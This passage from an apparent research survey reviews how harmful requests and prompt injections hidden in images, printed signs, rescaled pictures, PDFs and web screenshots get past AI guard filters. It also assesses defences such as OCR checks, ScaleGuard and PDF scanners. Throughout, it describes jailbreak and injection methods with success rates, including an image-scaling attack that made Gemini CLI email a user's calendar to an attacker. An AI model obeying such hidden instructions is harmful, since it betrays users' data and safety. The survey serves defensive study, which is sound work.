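Averaged over the seven languages, GPT-4.1 mini gave a harmful or inappropriate reply to about 1% of the typed prompts and 16% of those moved into a picture. The increase was small in English, from 1% to 5%, but much larger in Slovenian (2% to 21%) and Valencian (1% to 32%). Qwen2-VL-72B's rate hardly changed in English (2% to 3%) but rose from 9% to 29% in Slovenian. Llama 4 Scout's rate fell from 11% to 4% in English but rose from 5% to 22% in Slovenian.

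Derner and Batistič suggest that the models have had less safety training in the less common languages. That fits the results for Slovenian and Czech, where the rate rose sharply on all three models. It doesn't explain why the rate for German, which is well represented in training data, rose from 2% to 19% on GPT-4.1 mini. Translation errors may also have contributed, since the researchers checked only a sample of the translations. They also tried adding a typed jailbreak to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally come from the developer. On GPT-4.1 mini this often made the pictured prompts less effective, perhaps because the jailbreak itself made the model more likely to refuse.

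One proposed remedy is to run OCR on images and pass the text to an ordinary filter. For a Slovenian prompt, the OCR must be able to read Slovenian and the filter must be able to classify it. The models needed the least help in English, so a company that tested this safeguard only in English would miss the languages in which they needed more.

Newer commercial models may be better at resisting harmful requests in pictures. *0%, 45%, or 99%* states that developers have largely patched simple attacks of this kind on the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026, and reports that adding a picture changed attack success by between −13 and +4 points. In that comparison, the typed message still contained the disguised request and the picture only repeated it, so the figures don't show what the models do when the request is only in the picture.

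### Signs that redirect machines

When a vision-language model controls a robot or a vehicle, an attacker can give it instructions by putting a sign in front of the camera, without sending it a file. This is a prompt injection, and a guard that checks only the operator's typed command can't detect it.

The simplest version applies the iPod label attack to a robot. Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a household robot that had to find an object and carry it somewhere else, and they placed stickers bearing the object's name around the home. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 test runs (67.8%), and in those cases the robot could grasp and deliver the wrong object. The robot stored the false label in its map of the home, so the error persisted after the sticker was out of view. The result applies to robots that identify objects with CLIP or a similar model. The robot's standard object detector was not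 susceptible to written labels, so the researchers had to add CLIP to test the attack.

OCR would not help a guard much against these stickers, because it would extract a word such as "cup", which no classifier for harmful text should flag.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs bearing commands rather than labels on models that chose where a drone should land, what a car should do next and which object a drone should follow. The attack success rate reached 72.8% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for tracking in simulation, and at least 87% with a real robotic vehicle. Simply holding up a sign with an order on it often failed, though. In one driving scene with pedestrians in the road, GPT-4o correctly chose to stop despite a sign telling it to proceed, and followed the sign only after the researchers changed its colours. The high success rates come from an automated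 search over the signs' wording and appearance, so they measure what a persistent attacker can do after practising on the model.

An attacker may not need to know what the operator has asked. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, printed instructions on everyday objects such as paper bags and tested them on ten models without tailoring the words to the user's question. On a real ground vehicle, the attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of trials, depending on the model. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the test counted any reply containing the target word as a success, which favored the attacker. The attack also depended on the words being legible. In a simulated city, success against GPT-4o fell from 92% to 8% when the object carrying the words shrank from 13% of the image to 3%.

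Some models read such signs and then ignore them. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) overlaid instructions on images and tested whether seven models could read the words and whether the words changed their plans. Most of the models detected the text more than 80% of the time. Yet in the baseline tests, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the helpful ones, such as a notice that an appliance was out of order. GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading instructions and 65.0% of the helpful ones.

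GPT-5's record would be excellent for an assistant that summarises documents, but a robot has to obey some of the writing around it. Chang and colleagues describe three driving scenes that contain the same instruction to turn right. Following it takes the car around a roadblock in one scene and off a cliff in another, while in a third the instruction is irrelevant to the car's route. A guard that blocked every written instruction would block the useful one as well as the dangerous one.

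The proposed remedy divides the work among three AI agents. One lists the instructions visible in the scene, another decides whether to follow the user or the sign, and the third makes the plan. With this arrangement, GPT-5 followed 97.0% of the helpful instructions and still none of the misleading ones, but DeepSeek-VL-7B, a small open model, followed only 38.0% of the helpful ones. Most of the misleading instructions in these tests obviously conflicted with the task, such as one to throw away a credit card that the user wanted put on a shelf. A false notice that a working microwave is out of order would be much harder to catch, because a true notice would have the same wording.

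## Can the model read text that OCR misses or breaks up?

A guard that ran OCR would probably have read the plainly printed requests in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. To get past such a guard, an attacker needs a picture that the target model can read but OCR cannot, or one whose text the classifier won't flag even when OCR reads it correctly. Researchers have tried both, and the evidence for the second is stronger.

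### How OCR and the model read a line

*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes how Tesseract, the program behind Invariant Labs' OCR function, works. The software finds the regions of the page that contain text, cuts each region into single lines and rescales every line to a standard size. A neural network then works along the line and gives a probability for each possible character at every three pixels of width. A letter usually spans several steps, so the software merges repeats and deletes blanks, which turns "c, a, a, blank, t, t" into "cat". It searches the most likely sequences to pick the final string. If the first stage doesn't recognise a slanted or faint line as text, the network never receives that line, so later stages can't recover it.

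Conventional OCR also decodes each piece of text separately. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) points out that a language model may correct the spelling afterwards, but without the picture. A vision-language model can use the whole image and the words it has already produced to generate each new word. On a blurred medicine bottle, it may work out "Dosage" even if the "D" and the "g" are illegible, because the rest of the label makes that word likely.

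Using context also leads models to invent words. On Tang and Shin's blurred images, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL transcribed 57% of the words correctly, but it also invented 1.83 words for every word in the image. A target model may therefore act on a request it has partly guessed.

### Which reads degraded text better?

Few studies have run OCR engines and vision-language models on the same degraded text, and Tang and Shin's is the most useful. They had volunteers film household objects while walking backwards, so that each label became steadily smaller and blurrier. They then scored the transcripts from 0 to 1 by how well their words matched the label's, in any order. On the sharp opening frames, Google's commercial OCR service scored 0.822 and Hawkeye, a small vision-language model that Tang and Shin had trained on such videos, scored 0.892. Over all frames, Hawkeye scored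 0.728, EasyOCR 0.296 and Tesseract 0.162.

Hawkeye's training on this kind of footage explains little of the gap. On the full test set, which also included photographs, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.719 without such training, against 0.730 for a larger version of Hawkeye. These scores also understate what a target model can do with more time, because Tang and Shin allowed each model a single pass. They report that models read much better when they can reason about the image step by step, which takes one to seven minutes per image, longer than most guards could delay a message.

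How much text a guard misses also depends on its OCR engine. *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology* (2026) found that PaddleOCR, which is free, was about as accurate as Google's service, while Tesseract and EasyOCR did so badly that the researchers left them out of the later walking tests. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) found that PaddleOCR could still read 65.9% of the words in images degraded enough to weaken models' refusals. A guard built on Tesseract might miss a request that one built on PaddleOCR would mostly catch.

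A vision-language model can read blurred text less accurately than an OCR tool. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested ten systems on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and all of them did well on clean text. Blurring the text raised EasyOCR's character error rate only from 2.82% to 3.05%. It raised the error rate of DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model built for transcription, from 3.58% to 111.8% (the rate can exceed 100% because invented characters count as errors). Qwen, a general vision-language model, was nearly as stable as EasyOCR. A guard that replaced EasyOCR with DeepSeek-OCR could therefore read blurred Hindi less accurately than before.

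None of these comparisons passed the OCR output to a harm classifier. They measure how many words an extractor loses, which is only one factor in a guard's miss rate.

### Making OCR read the wrong words

An attacker can also alter clear text so that OCR transcribes it as something else. Song and Shmatikov started with a clean image of a word and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to make Tesseract's network favour a different word, while keeping the changes small. They tried 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings in 16 fonts. In most fonts, Tesseract returned the opposite word more than 90% of the time, for instance "fire" for "hire". Altered letters could not be pasted from one word into another, because the network's reading of each letter depends on the letters around it.

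Song and Shmatikov then tested a system built like an extraction-based guard, in which a text classifier read Tesseract's output and rated film reviews as positive or negative. From each of two collections, they chose 250 reviews that the classifier had rated correctly. After they altered the images, accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on short reviews and to 0% on longer ones. They needed to change only 1% or 2% of the words in the longer reviews. Harm classifiers may be harder to mislead than these review classifiers, but they also depend on the transcript.

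Song and Shmatikov needed full access to the OCR software, and they list poor transfer to other systems as a limitation. Poor transfer is partly useful to an attacker who wants to mislead a guard's text extractor without affecting how the target model reads the text, but it is a problem if he doesn't know which extractor the guard uses. Printing is another obstacle. Changes large enough to survive it usually made Tesseract reject the image, though one altered word did survive printing and scanning.

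A tiny change to an image can make OCR misread a word. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), flipping one pixel in a black-and-white picture of a four-letter word made Tesseract return a different English word for about half of the 100 words tested.

An attacker who can only submit images and read the returned text has a much harder job. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on DeepSeek-OCR. Their program submits pairs of copies of a page with opposite random changes and compares the transcripts to infer which changes do the most damage, using up to 181 queries per page. They counted an attack as successful if almost nothing of the original transcript remained, and none of the nine pages they completed met that standard. Attempts to substitute chosen words left the output unchanged on the Chinese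 test pages. On one demonstration page outside the formal test, the model began repeating itself, and the transcript grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411.

That standard is stricter than necessary for an attacker who only wants a few telling words to disappear from the transcript. But the attacker can normally see only whether the guard blocked the upload, which is far less information than a transcript provides.

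### FigStep and faint text

OCR can still read the words in a FigStep attack. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) rewords a forbidden question as the heading of an unfinished list, puts the heading in an image and adds a harmless typed request to complete the list. On 500 questions and six open models, the average attack success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for the original typed questions. The paper counts a question as a success if any of five attempts worked, which favours the attacker, and the models are now old.

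Gong and colleagues tested OCR as a defence. EasyOCR detected the text 88.98% of the time, but when Llama 2, a chat model, judged whether the extracted text was harmful, it flagged only 40%, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30%. Most of the failures therefore came from misjudging text that OCR had already extracted. A purpose-built classifier such as WildGuard might do better. In the paper *0%, 45%, or 99%*, WildGuard blocked every plainly worded typed request, though a list heading may sound less like a request.

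The study also tested a variant designed to evade OCR, with text almost the same colour as the background. On 50 questions, it succeeded 52% to 68% of the time against three models, compared with 82% to 92% for the clearly printed version. The study doesn't report how much of the faint text EasyOCR could read, so it doesn't establish that the variant evades OCR. Increasing the contrast before running OCR would probably recover much of the text, because the OCR program receives the same colour difference that the model relies on.

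A guard might instead learn to treat strange lettering as suspicious, but then it would also block harmless pictures with unusual fonts. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested a jailbreak detector for this fault by varying the font, size and colour of the text in FigStep images and covering parts of it, then doing the same to harmless prompts. The detector still separated the two groups well, which suggests it was responding to more than the lettering.

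### Splitting a request into legible pieces

A third version of FigStep cuts the picture into segments that each look harmless and sends them together, leaving the model to join them. Gong and colleagues tried it on GPT-4V and GPT-4o:

| Form of the request | Attack success rate, GPT-4V | Attack success rate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, without FigStep | 18% | 28% |
| FigStep, clear text | 34% | 48% |
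| FigStep, faint text | 52% | 56% |
| FigStep, split into segments | 70% | 62% |

OpenAI's system card says that GPT-4V had an OCR check at launch, so these attacks may have got past a real filter that checks extracted text. But the study did not distinguish blocks by the filter from refusals by the model, and splitting may have worked mainly by getting round the model's safety training.

Splitting text into pieces should fail against a guard that collects all the pieces and joins them correctly. It succeeds if the guard scores each piece alone, much as the intrusion detectors of the 1990s missed attacks spread over several packets. Model Armor's main methods and Sightengine's video service handle one image or frame at a time, so the customer would have to join the pieces. Even then, the pieces may end up in the wrong order, because OCR software usually arranges text by its position on the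 page, while an attacker can tell the model in a typed message to read the pieces in another order. To find the intended order, the guard would have to interpret that message too.

Joining the pieces may not be enough if the attacker also rewords them. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Text-DJ, in which a language model breaks a harmful request into milder questions. The attack puts these questions in images, scatters them among images of unrelated questions about science and culture, and asks the target model to answer the relevant ones. On 750 harmful requests, its success rate ranged from 44.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 64.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. This rate counts unsafe replies, so some successes may not fully answer the original request.

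Chen and colleagues put guards in front of three Qwen3-VL models. None of the guards relies on OCR, and OpenAI's moderation service and GuardReasoner-VL both accept images directly. The table gives the attack success rate with the guards in place.

| Target model | No guard | OpenAI moderation | GuardReasoner-VL-3B | GuardReasoner-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.1% | 48.1% | 44.9% | 39.2% |
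| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.7% | 52.7% | 48.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 53.1% | 54.3% |

OpenAI's service made no difference, and GuardReasoner-VL stopped less than a fifth of the successful attacks on any of the models. Yet in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, GuardReasoner-VL had blocked nearly all the requests that were printed whole and plainly. It can evidently read text in pictures, so it probably failed here because it didn't recognise what the scattered questions mean together. Adding OCR would not obviously help. Text-DJ keeps enough contrast for the text to be legible, so OCR should return most of the questions, but the classifier would still have to pick out the related ones and infer their purpose.

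The target models had the same weakness. When Chen and colleagues left the harmful request whole, the attack consistently failed, even with unrelated questions around it. When they split the request but left out the unrelated questions, the models again recognised and refused it. The attack was also less successful when they typed all the questions instead of presenting them as images.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why does weak-OOD help?*, offer an explanation for why mild disruption helps an attacker. They studied three attacks that shuffle parts of an image, surround it with distracting pictures or blend it with another image. Against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Doubao-1.6, the attacks succeeded more often with moderate disruption, then less often as disruption increased further. In a Qwen model, shuffling weakened the activity associated with refusal faster than it weakened the model's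 grasp of the request. They suggest this is because models learn to interpret images from very varied material, while their safety training covers far fewer forms. Shuffling may also hinder OCR by breaking up the lines of text it decodes, though the study did not test this.

### Tiny, rotated and blurred text

Two 2026 studies from Cisco, a maker of network equipment and security products, measured how legibility affects attacks on the target model. The larger study, *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), sent 1,000 adversarial prompts to four models with the hosting company's guardrails turned off. It sent each prompt as typed text and as images of black text on white, at twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. At 20 pixels, it compared ten versions of the image, one undistorted and nine changed by rotation, blur, noise, altered colours or a combination of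 these. The table gives the attack success rate in some of these conditions.

| Form of the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Picture, 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Picture, 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Picture, 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Picture, 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
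| Picture, 20 pixels, rotated 90 degrees | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Picture, 20 pixels, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the study reports the undistorted 20-pixel condition twice, with rates of 48.2% and 43.4% for Qwen3-VL. The drop at 6 pixels is much larger and appears in all four models. It also fits Tang and Shin's measurements on clean digital text, in which Qwen3-VL models stayed accurate down to letters about 5 pixels high, while GPT-4o began to fail at about 7.2. A prompt in tiny print may therefore be a threat to only some models.

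Prompts worked much better on GPT-4o and Claude when typed than when shown as images. This is partly because many of them contained strings of characters that researchers had computed to weaken a model's refusals, and such strings may lose their effect in an image. The success rate for that group on GPT-4o fell from 76.4% when typed to 4.9% as images. But the rate also fell for the three other kinds of prompt, so GPT-4o seems to have been more cautious about requests in images generally, at least in this test.

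Whether moving a prompt into a picture helps an attacker depends on how many typed prompts the guard catches. Suppose a guard stops a share *c* of the typed prompts that would otherwise succeed, and none of the pictured ones. Typed prompts then succeed against GPT-4o at a rate of (1 − *c*) × 35.6%, which falls below the 7.7% rate for pictured prompts only if *c* is above about 78%. For Qwen3-VL the threshold is about 1.4%, so nearly any text-only guard would make pictures more effective. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, WildGuard blocked fewer than a third of the requests disguised as a programming exercise. With a guard that weak, typed prompts would still succeed more often than pictured ones against GPT-4o.

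#### What embedding distance measures

Balakrishnan and Mendapara's work with Garg also looked for a simple way to predict which pictures would succeed. Some embedding models, like CLIP, turn both images and text into vectors. The researchers scaled the vector for the picture and the vector for the typed prompt to length 1, then measured the distance between them:

distance = | picture vector − text vector |

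The distance is 0 if the two vectors are identical and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. With one embedding model, JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at a font size of 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

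Most of this relationship seems to come from the very small sizes. Between 10 and 28 pixels, the JinaCLIP distance kept falling, from 1.192 to 1.090, while the success rate against GPT-4o hardly changed, from 6.4% to 5.7%. Distance seems to indicate whether a model can read the text at all much better than whether it will comply. At 20 pixels, the group of prompts with the smallest average distance, 1.07, never succeeded against GPT-4o, while another group averaged 1.12 and succeeded 38.4% of the time.

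A blog post by Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues proposes using the distance to flag risky images with little computation. The experiment measured it by comparing each picture with its original text, which a guard wouldn't have. The post suggests that a guard could compare each image with known attacks, but a newly worded request might not resemble any of them.

#### Perturbations that restore the text

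If an attack is more likely to work when the picture's vector is closer to the text's, then reducing that distance might make a failed attack succeed. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) tested this with adversarial perturbations that reduced the distance in four open embedding models. The method did not require access to the target models, but each picture took about two and a half hours of computing.

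The test used 50 prompts for each kind of distortion. All had succeeded as attacks on GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both as distorted images. After the perturbation, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% for Claude on heavily blurred text, and from 0% to 16% for GPT-4o on text rotated by 90 degrees. Mistral, which was already easy to attack, sometimes became harder to attack, and the success rate against it on text with combined distortions fell from 86% to 74%.

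The researchers sorted the failures to find out why the rates changed, and found that in some cases the perturbation had made the text readable. Claude's empty replies to the 50 blurred pictures fell from 39 to 14. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o's reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but only one attack succeeded. Once GPT-4o could read the requests, its safety training led it to refuse more of them, and its refusals rose from 10 to 28.

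In other cases the model refused less often. Claude's refusals on rotated text fell from 27 to 19, and its empty replies fell from 13 to 8. This is weaker evidence, because the prompts had already failed and a model's answers can vary between attempts. A few might have succeeded on a second try without any perturbation, and the study reports no such comparison. The selection also favoured prompts that worked well at a legible size, so 28% is not an estimate for harmful pictures in general.

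Balakrishnan and Mendapara state that they did not test detection-based defences, which would include a guard with OCR. But Cisco's blog post about the study, *Reading Between the Pixels*, described the result as degraded images that evade OCR detectors while remaining readable to the model. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* that the researchers had demonstrated this, and SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* also said that the text became no clearer to OCR tools.

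The claim may be true, since Tesseract and EasyOCR did badly on Tang and Shin's blurred labels. But the researchers designed the perturbations to make text recognisable to several image encoders at once, and the same changes might also make it easier for an OCR engine to read. Running a few OCR engines on the pictures before and after perturbing them would settle the question.

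## How do resizing and file parsing give the two readers different inputs?

A guard and a target model can both read accurately and still reach different results for the same upload, because software often gives them different versions of it. Many services shrink large pictures to save computing time and convert documents to text before the model receives them. If the guard checks only the original upload, nothing has checked the version the model reads.

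Ordinary shrinking can give the guard and the target model different inputs even without an attack. For example, small print may disappear from the guard's thumbnail but stay legible in the target model's copy. An attacker can also craft an image that shows a completely different picture when shrunk.

### How shrinking can change a picture

Take one row of a picture, eight pixels long, with brightness values from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

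200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200, 0

The simplest way to shrink the row to two pixels is to keep every fourth value. That leaves 0, 0, which is solid black, although three quarters of the original row is light grey. The other six values do not affect the result, so an attacker could set them to match a holiday photograph and the small row would stay black.

Averaging each group of four gives (200 + 200 + 200 + 0) / 4 = 150, so the small row becomes two mid-grey pixels. Because all eight values now affect the result, the attacker has to blacken the whole row to get black pixels, which anyone looking at the original would notice.

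In a full picture, shrinking discards pixels in both directions, so keeping every fourth one uses only 1 in 16. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a general limit, which for equal shrinking in both directions is:

share of pixels that count ≤ (window width / reduction factor)²

When software shrinks a picture, it combines a stretch of original pixels, called the window, into each new pixel. If it keeps single pixels, the window is 1 pixel wide, so shrinking the width and height fourfold uses only (1/4)², or 1/16, of the original pixels. Bilinear scaling, a common method, has a fixed window of 2 in some software, so it uses at most a quarter of the pixels in a fourfold reduction and at most 1 in 25 in a tenfold reduction. An attacker can exploit this by uploading a larger picture. Full averaging widens the window to match the reduction factor, so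 every pixel affects the result however large the upload is.

### From a sheep to a stolen calendar

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an automated attack that exploits this weakness. The attack program makes a small change to one picture so that its shrunken copy matches a different picture. One of the resulting images looked like a sheep to people, but image-recognition services labelled it a wolf.

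The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, which commercial services don't disclose. Xiao and colleagues worked them out by sending up to 150 test images and checking the labels returned. They altered 935 photographs of other things so that each would become a picture of a sheep when scaled down. Services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one a sheep or a goat. Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with over 90% confidence. The researchers suggested that the same trick could get banned pictures past content moderators, but did not test this.

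Resizing can hide a harmful image from a guard in two ways. If the guard shrinks its copy, it may check a harmless decoy while people on the platform see the harmful original. The decoy may instead be the full-size original, which the guard checks, while the target model receives a shrunken version that shows the harmful image.

Quiring and colleagues tested whether 36 volunteers would notice such images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, most attack images went unnoticed when they had to be shrunk more than fivefold. With the bilinear and bicubic methods of a third library, Pillow, the volunteers spotted the hidden picture every time, because those methods use a wider window the more they shrink the image. The researchers then attacked full averaging directly. They could still make the small image show whatever they chose, but parts of it were visible in the full-size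 image every time.

The same study offers a repair for services that must keep a vulnerable scaling method. Before shrinking the picture, the software replaces each pixel that the method will use with the median of nearby pixels that it will ignore. An attacker has to change about half of those neighbours to control the median. The repair stopped every standard attack, and attacks designed to beat it left obvious traces. Quiring, Müller and Rieck later reported in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) that they could also reliably detect attacks that replace the whole small image, even when the attacker adapts to the detector.

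The problem returned in AI assistants despite these defences. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company Trail of Bits hid written instructions in pictures so that the words appeared only after a service shrank the pictures. One such picture led Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, to send a user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The attack also relied on a default setting that let the assistant use tools from Zapier, a service that connects applications, without asking the user.

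The attack also worked on Google Assistant, Gemini's website and Genspark. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, the user saw the full-size picture while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack but did not report success rates or test guards. But a guard that checked the original upload would have received the same innocent-looking picture as the user.

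Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, automated the search for such images. Their program alters a picture, sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and uses the reply to choose the next alteration. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of 84.5%, against 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt. The evidence for that comparison is weak because the results section gives 87% and 91% for two versions of the search but no figure for non-adaptive attacks, and the tests used 20 images and one model.

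It is also unclear how much scaling contributed to the attack's success. The success rate stayed between 86% and 92% whichever scaling method the researchers used, whereas Trail of Bits needed a different approach for each. Some of the images may have worked as ordinary adversarial perturbations. The paper reports no tests of the images at full size, which would have helped to settle this.

### Words that survive averaging

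In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead had an image generator work an instruction into a richly textured scene, such as foliage or woven fabric. The broad pattern of light and shade forms the words, as in İncidelen and colleagues' double-lettered images, and they become easier to recognise as the fine texture disappears.

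The researchers made 300 of these images and counted a success only if a model failed to report the words at 512 by 512 pixels but reported them in the shrunken copy. Averaged over four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate depended heavily on the final size:

| Size after shrinking, in pixels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
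| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack therefore mainly endangers systems that work from thumbnails. Its effect on agents was even smaller. With the images on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% in the baseline condition, but took a related action in only 4.00% (12 of 300 images), up from 2.33% (7 of 300). GPT-4o acted in 3.67% of cases, up from 1.67%.

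Averaging does almost nothing against these images, because their broad pattern doesn't depend on a few chosen pixels. In a separate test on 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with averaging. Median filtering, blurring and JPEG compression were no more effective than averaging.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with ScaleGuard, which has a model read the picture at full size and in nine smaller copies. It rejects the picture if words that are absent at full size repeatedly appear in the copies. This reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attackers had one round of practice against it, the rate was 15.0% with ScaleGuard and 42.5% without. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the main test, though a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 4%. The researchers did not measure the delay caused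 by reading each picture ten times.

### PDFs with two sets of words

A PDF is mostly a set of instructions for drawing pages. It stores each character as a code, and a font supplies the shape for that code. A separate table can specify which letter each code stands for, so people can search the document or copy from it. The file can also attach replacement text to a passage, for example to help screen readers. The format doesn't require any of this text to match the shapes on the page. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) gives an example in which the page shows the word "SAFE" and the attached text is "FRAUD".

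Liu and Ming call such a file a split-view PDF, and they found 25 ways to make one. Three substitute other text for what the page shows. Eleven hide extra text, for instance by printing it in white on white or placing it beyond the edge of the page. Three rely on the file storing columns in a different order from the one people read them in. The remaining eight leave out font information, so extraction programs decode the letters differently. More than half of the methods hide no text, so a filter that looks for invisible writing can't catch them.

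Liu and Ming tested 16 programs that process PDFs and found that they differed widely. Of the 25 methods, 9 worked against Adobe Acrobat and 22 against Pdfium, an open-source program. A guard and a target model can therefore get different words from the same file even when both rely on extracted text. None of the six text-extraction tools in the study returned the attached replacement text, but GPT-5.4 received it through OpenAI's programming interface. A guard built on any of those six tools would have received "SAFE" while the model received "FRAUD". Similarly, Windows and Linux once rebuilt the same network message differently.

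Liu and Ming measured the effect on answers by giving seven commercial AI services one-page PDFs containing a false but harmless claim that only extraction would reveal. They asked for a summary or a short answer and counted a method as working if the false claim appeared in at least one of ten attempts. Most of the methods that worked did so in at least eight of the ten. When they removed the trick from the files, none of 1,260 replies contained the false claim. They did not test whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in this way.

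The results depended on how the file reached the model. The table shows how many of the 25 methods worked on three of the models.

| Model | Developer's programming interface | Another company's cloud | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | – | 0 for short files, 21 at 120 pages |

The software that prepares the file can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ in ability, but the same 15 methods worked on all three through Anthropic's API. A company that tested its guard with one of these routes would learn little about the others.

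Gemini's web chat appears to switch abruptly from page images to extracted text when a file is long enough. Liu and Ming padded their files with harmless pages and kept the false claim on the last one. At 1, 40 and 80 pages, none of the 25 methods worked, as if the model were reading an image of each page. At 120 pages, 21 methods worked, as if it were reading extracted text instead. The service didn't notify the user of any change. The researchers inferred the switch from the answers and suggest that the service may do this because reading page images takes more work as the file gets longer.

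A guard that always read page images would read the same input as Gemini's web chat at 80 pages, but it would miss the false claim at 120. A guard that always extracted text would catch the substituted words in the long file. In the short file, however, it would check words that the model never received, and it might skip pictures inside the document, as Model Armor does.

### Detecting a doctored PDF

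Liu and Ming consider consistently reading page images the strongest defence against these files, because text that doesn't appear on the page can't reach the model. But drawing the pages of an academic paper and running Tesseract on them took more than 20 seconds on average. Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that takes under 0.3 seconds and looks for suspicious structures inside the file instead. It flagged all 25 of their own test files, as expected, since they had written a rule for each.

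The scanner raised a high-confidence warning about fonts in 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers. The researchers checked 30 of these by hand, and all were false alarms, because common typesetting software leaves out the table that links codes to letters. They recommend using the scanner to pick files for closer inspection, not to block them.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested how much worse a guard performs when it receives only the extracted text. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and compared several detectors on 2,919 files held back for testing. PromptGuard, a prompt injection classifier from Meta, received the extracted text and caught only 25.2% of the files with hidden instructions. A detector that combined the text with evidence from the file's structure, such as tiny fonts and off-page positions, caught 971 of 973.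 It also flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files, or 4.0%, for an F1 score of 0.960.

PromptGuard failed mostly because it misclassified hidden text that extraction had recovered. Some of the instructions steered a summary or imitated a policy notice, and these may look ordinary when nothing shows that the author hid them. Structure alone wasn't enough either, as the best detector that ignored the wording had an F1 score of 0.651.

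The comparison makes the combined detector look better than it is, because the detector was trained on files made by the same generator. Thienpreecha and Subramanian recognised this problem and excluded a simple text classifier with a perfect score from their main results because it had learned to recognise the generator's telltale phrases. They also tested the combined detector on kinds of hiding that were absent from its training data. For messages spelled out by the first letters of lines or words, it ranked the doctored file above its harmless counterpart only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study included no scanned documents and no attackers who adapted to the detector.

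### Web pages as code and as screenshots

A web agent and its guard can also receive different inputs. A web page is a file of code that a browser draws on the screen, and an agent may work from the code, from screenshots or from both. If the guard reads the code and the agent reads screenshots, the guard will miss words that are part of a picture. It may also check words that the agent never receives, such as comments in the code that browsers do not display. If the agent reads the code and the guard reads screenshots, an attacker can hide instructions from the guard in those comments.

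In 2025 the browser maker Brave reported an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The attack put instructions in text so faint that a person would hardly notice it, and Comet read them from a screenshot. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes Brave's warning that if a user is signed in to a bank or email account, asking such a browser to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data.

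A guard that reads page code can catch faint text typed into the page, because the code includes that text whatever its colour. If the text is inside a picture, the guard will miss it, because the code contains only the picture's address. Checking the screenshot covers both cases, provided that the guard can read text as faint as the model can.

### Checking what the model will receive

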